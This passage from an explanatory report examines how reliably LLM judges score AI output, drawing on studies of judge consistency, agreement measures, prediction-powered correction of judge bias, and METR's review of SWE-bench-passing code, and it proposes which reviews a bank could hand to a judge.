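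### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

A bank may prefer to run its AI judge on its own computers because complaints contain personal information. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small models that can run this way, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

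LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But the correlation with people's average scores was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, and it varied greatly by task. Both models scored answers too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by 9.5.

| Type of question | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
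| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

These results may not carry over to stronger judges. The answers came from a very small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and each row covers only 60 of them. The nine people also agreed far more closely than most of the expert panels described earlier, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. Still, the test shows that running a judge repeatedly cannot replace checking it against people.

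An AI judge can repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. In Shergadwala's experiment, four models judged 320 outputs 90 times each, at a setting that minimises random variation. Their verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time. But when the models checked whether a text was within its word limit, the most common word count appeared in only about 19% of the runs for one application and 30% for the other. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything a program can count or match exactly, and keeping AI judges for questions of meaning and style.

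### Different measures favour different judges

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six LLM judges for Bloomberg Law, a legal research service. The judges scored a passage's relevance to a lawyer's query from 1 to 4, and the researchers compared these scores with human scores.

| Measure | GPT-4o | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score | 56% | 26% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.07 |
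| Gwet's AC2, with credit for near misses | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.68 |

LLaMA2 matched people's scores about as often as random guessing among four scores would, but it ranked the passages almost as well as GPT-4o did. It could therefore help rank search results, but not decide which passages score at least 3.

Pradhan and colleagues favour Gwet's AC2 because, unlike kappa, it stays stable when most scores fall into one category. That is a sound reason, but the version in the table is also lenient, giving a score that is one point off on a four-point scale about 89% of full credit. The bank should choose its measure based on how it will use the scores, before it sees which judge performs best.

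The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare two research systems on 117 queries, taking the majority verdict of ten runs. GPT-4o preferred the newer system on relevance, completeness and correctness. But the agreement figures cover only the relevance of search results, so they don't show that GPT-4o can judge completeness. The newer system also used GPT-4 to write its answers. If GPT-4o favours text from related models, ten runs would not remove that bias.

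### Sixteen managers and one judge

One result seems to show an AI judge outperforming experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers scored an AI system's advice in ten business scenarios. Each manager gave 40 scores on a five-point scale, rating the advice in each scenario on four criteria, such as whether it respected the stated constraints. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the same advice. The rank correlation between two managers' scores averaged 0.158, while the correlation between the judge's scores and the average of all 16 managers' scores was 0.715.

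The two figures are not comparable, because the average of 16 managers' scores is a much steadier target than one manager's. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of that average is

16 × 0.158 / (1 + 15 × 0.158) ≈ 0.75,

compared with 0.158 for one manager. Anyone who shares some of the panel's general view will correlate better with the average than with a single member.

A fairer comparison would measure the judge and the managers against the same kind of target. The study does not report the figures needed for this, but its averages allow a rough estimate if all the managers are about equally reliable.

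| Compared with | Judge | Typical manager |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | about 0.33 | 0.158 |
| The panel's average | 0.715 | about 0.34 (average of the other 15) |

The judge is still ahead, but by a factor of about two instead of four and a half. This is evidence that the judge was closer than a typical manager to what managers think on average. It doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were better, because nobody knows which advice would have worked. There were also only ten scenarios for each criterion, so the correlation of 0.70 for whether the manager agreed with the advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

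The judge also scored much lower than the managers, averaging 3.53 against their 4.58. It came within one point of their average in 57.5% of cases. A judge that gave every answer 4.58 could not tell good advice from bad, yet it would have come within one point in at least 70% of cases, because the maximum score is 5 and the average can only be that high if few scores are low. Like LLaMA2 in the Bloomberg test, Claude was better at ranking the answers than at matching people's scores.

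### Correcting a biased judge with a sample

If an AI judge is too harsh or too lenient, the bank can measure the bias and remove it from its estimates. In prediction-powered estimation, the judge scores every output and experts score a random sample. The bank then uses the difference between the judge's and the experts' scores on that sample to correct the judge's overall score.

Suppose the judge reads all 5,000 summaries and flags 400 of them (8%) as faulty. Experts then check a random 200 without seeing its verdicts. They find 20 faulty summaries (10%), while the judge had flagged only 14 of the 200 (7%). The judge's rate on the sample is three percentage points too low, so the estimate for the month is

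8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%, or about 550 faulty summaries.

The experts' sample alone would give an estimate of 10%. The combined estimate is higher because the judge flagged a larger share of the whole month's summaries than of the sample, which suggests the sample had slightly fewer faults than usual.

The benefit depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about a summary. Suppose that 13 of the judge's 14 flags were right and that it missed seven other faults. The judge and the experts would then disagree on eight summaries, and the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the experts' sample alone. To match that without the judge, the experts would have to review about 460 summaries in total. Using the judge therefore saves them about 260 reviews, or 39 hours at nine minutes each.

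If the judge disagreed with the experts on 24 summaries, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and the bank would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. As a rough rule, the judge helps only if it disagrees with the experts on fewer summaries than the experts find faulty, which is hard when faults are rare.

The method also can't correct the experts' own errors, and it fails if the sample isn't random. Pradhan and colleagues mention related work by Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), who used AI-generated labels to calculate confidence intervals for search quality.

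Above all, the correction applies to the total, not to any one customer. In the example, about 170 of the 4,600 summaries that the judge accepted would be faulty, and the bank would not know which ones.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have automated tests that are more exact than an AI judge, yet people still reject much of the code that passes them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In this benchmark, AI agents fix problems in real software and automated tests check the results. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

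METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, maintainers would therefore accept its change on only about 30%. Maintainers sometimes reject good work too, but METR's figure allows for this inconsistency. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the researchers mixed in human-written changes of known quality as a baseline.

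The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human developer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. METR also sent maintainers only the changes that had passed the tests and assumed that they would have rejected the rest, so the study could not identify good changes that the tests had wrongly failed.

METR's *Research Update Towards Reconciling Slowdown with Time Horizons* (2025) helps to explain the gap. Its researchers checked agents' code by hand for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation and formatting, and other quality problems. *METR Research Update Algorithmic vs Holistic Evaluation* reports that the code often worked but was not ready to use, though the sample was only 18 tasks. The bank's equivalent would be a summary that gets every fee right but omits the lost job.

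### What the bank could delegate

The studies support different arrangements for different reviews. The table applies their findings to the bank, but the rows on omissions and liability are based mostly on judgement.

| Review | Who or what should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the fees match the account, and is the redress category a valid one? | Ordinary code | A program can check these exactly |
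| Does the letter support each statement in the summary? | AI judge, with a monthly expert sample | The question is specific and the evidence is in the letter |
| Is the new version of the assistant better than the old one? | AI judge, with an expert sample from both versions | Errors on single cases partly cancel out |
| Which accepted summaries deserve a second look? | AI judge, alongside the random audit | A wrong flag costs only a few minutes |
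| Does the summary omit a material fact? | A handler, with the judge's list of possible omissions afterwards | None of these studies measured how well judges find omissions |
| Does a sentence admit liability? | The lawyer | One miss could be expensive |
| What does the bank owe this customer? | A handler | Someone with authority has to answer for the decision |
| What should the rubric require? | Experts from each department | The judge can only apply the standards it receives |

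An AI judge is best suited to narrow questions that can be answered from the text under review. MKA's automated grader, which marked specific criteria, agreed with experts far more often than GDPval's, which compared whole pieces of work.

Omissions are the most valuable case to test, because the bank's handlers may miss many of them. The bank already plants omissions in old summaries to test its handlers, and it could give the same summaries to the AI judge. Like a second handler, the judge is useful for the omissions it catches that the handlers missed. A judge that finds 40% of all omissions could therefore be more useful than one that finds 80%, if it catches more of those the handlers missed.
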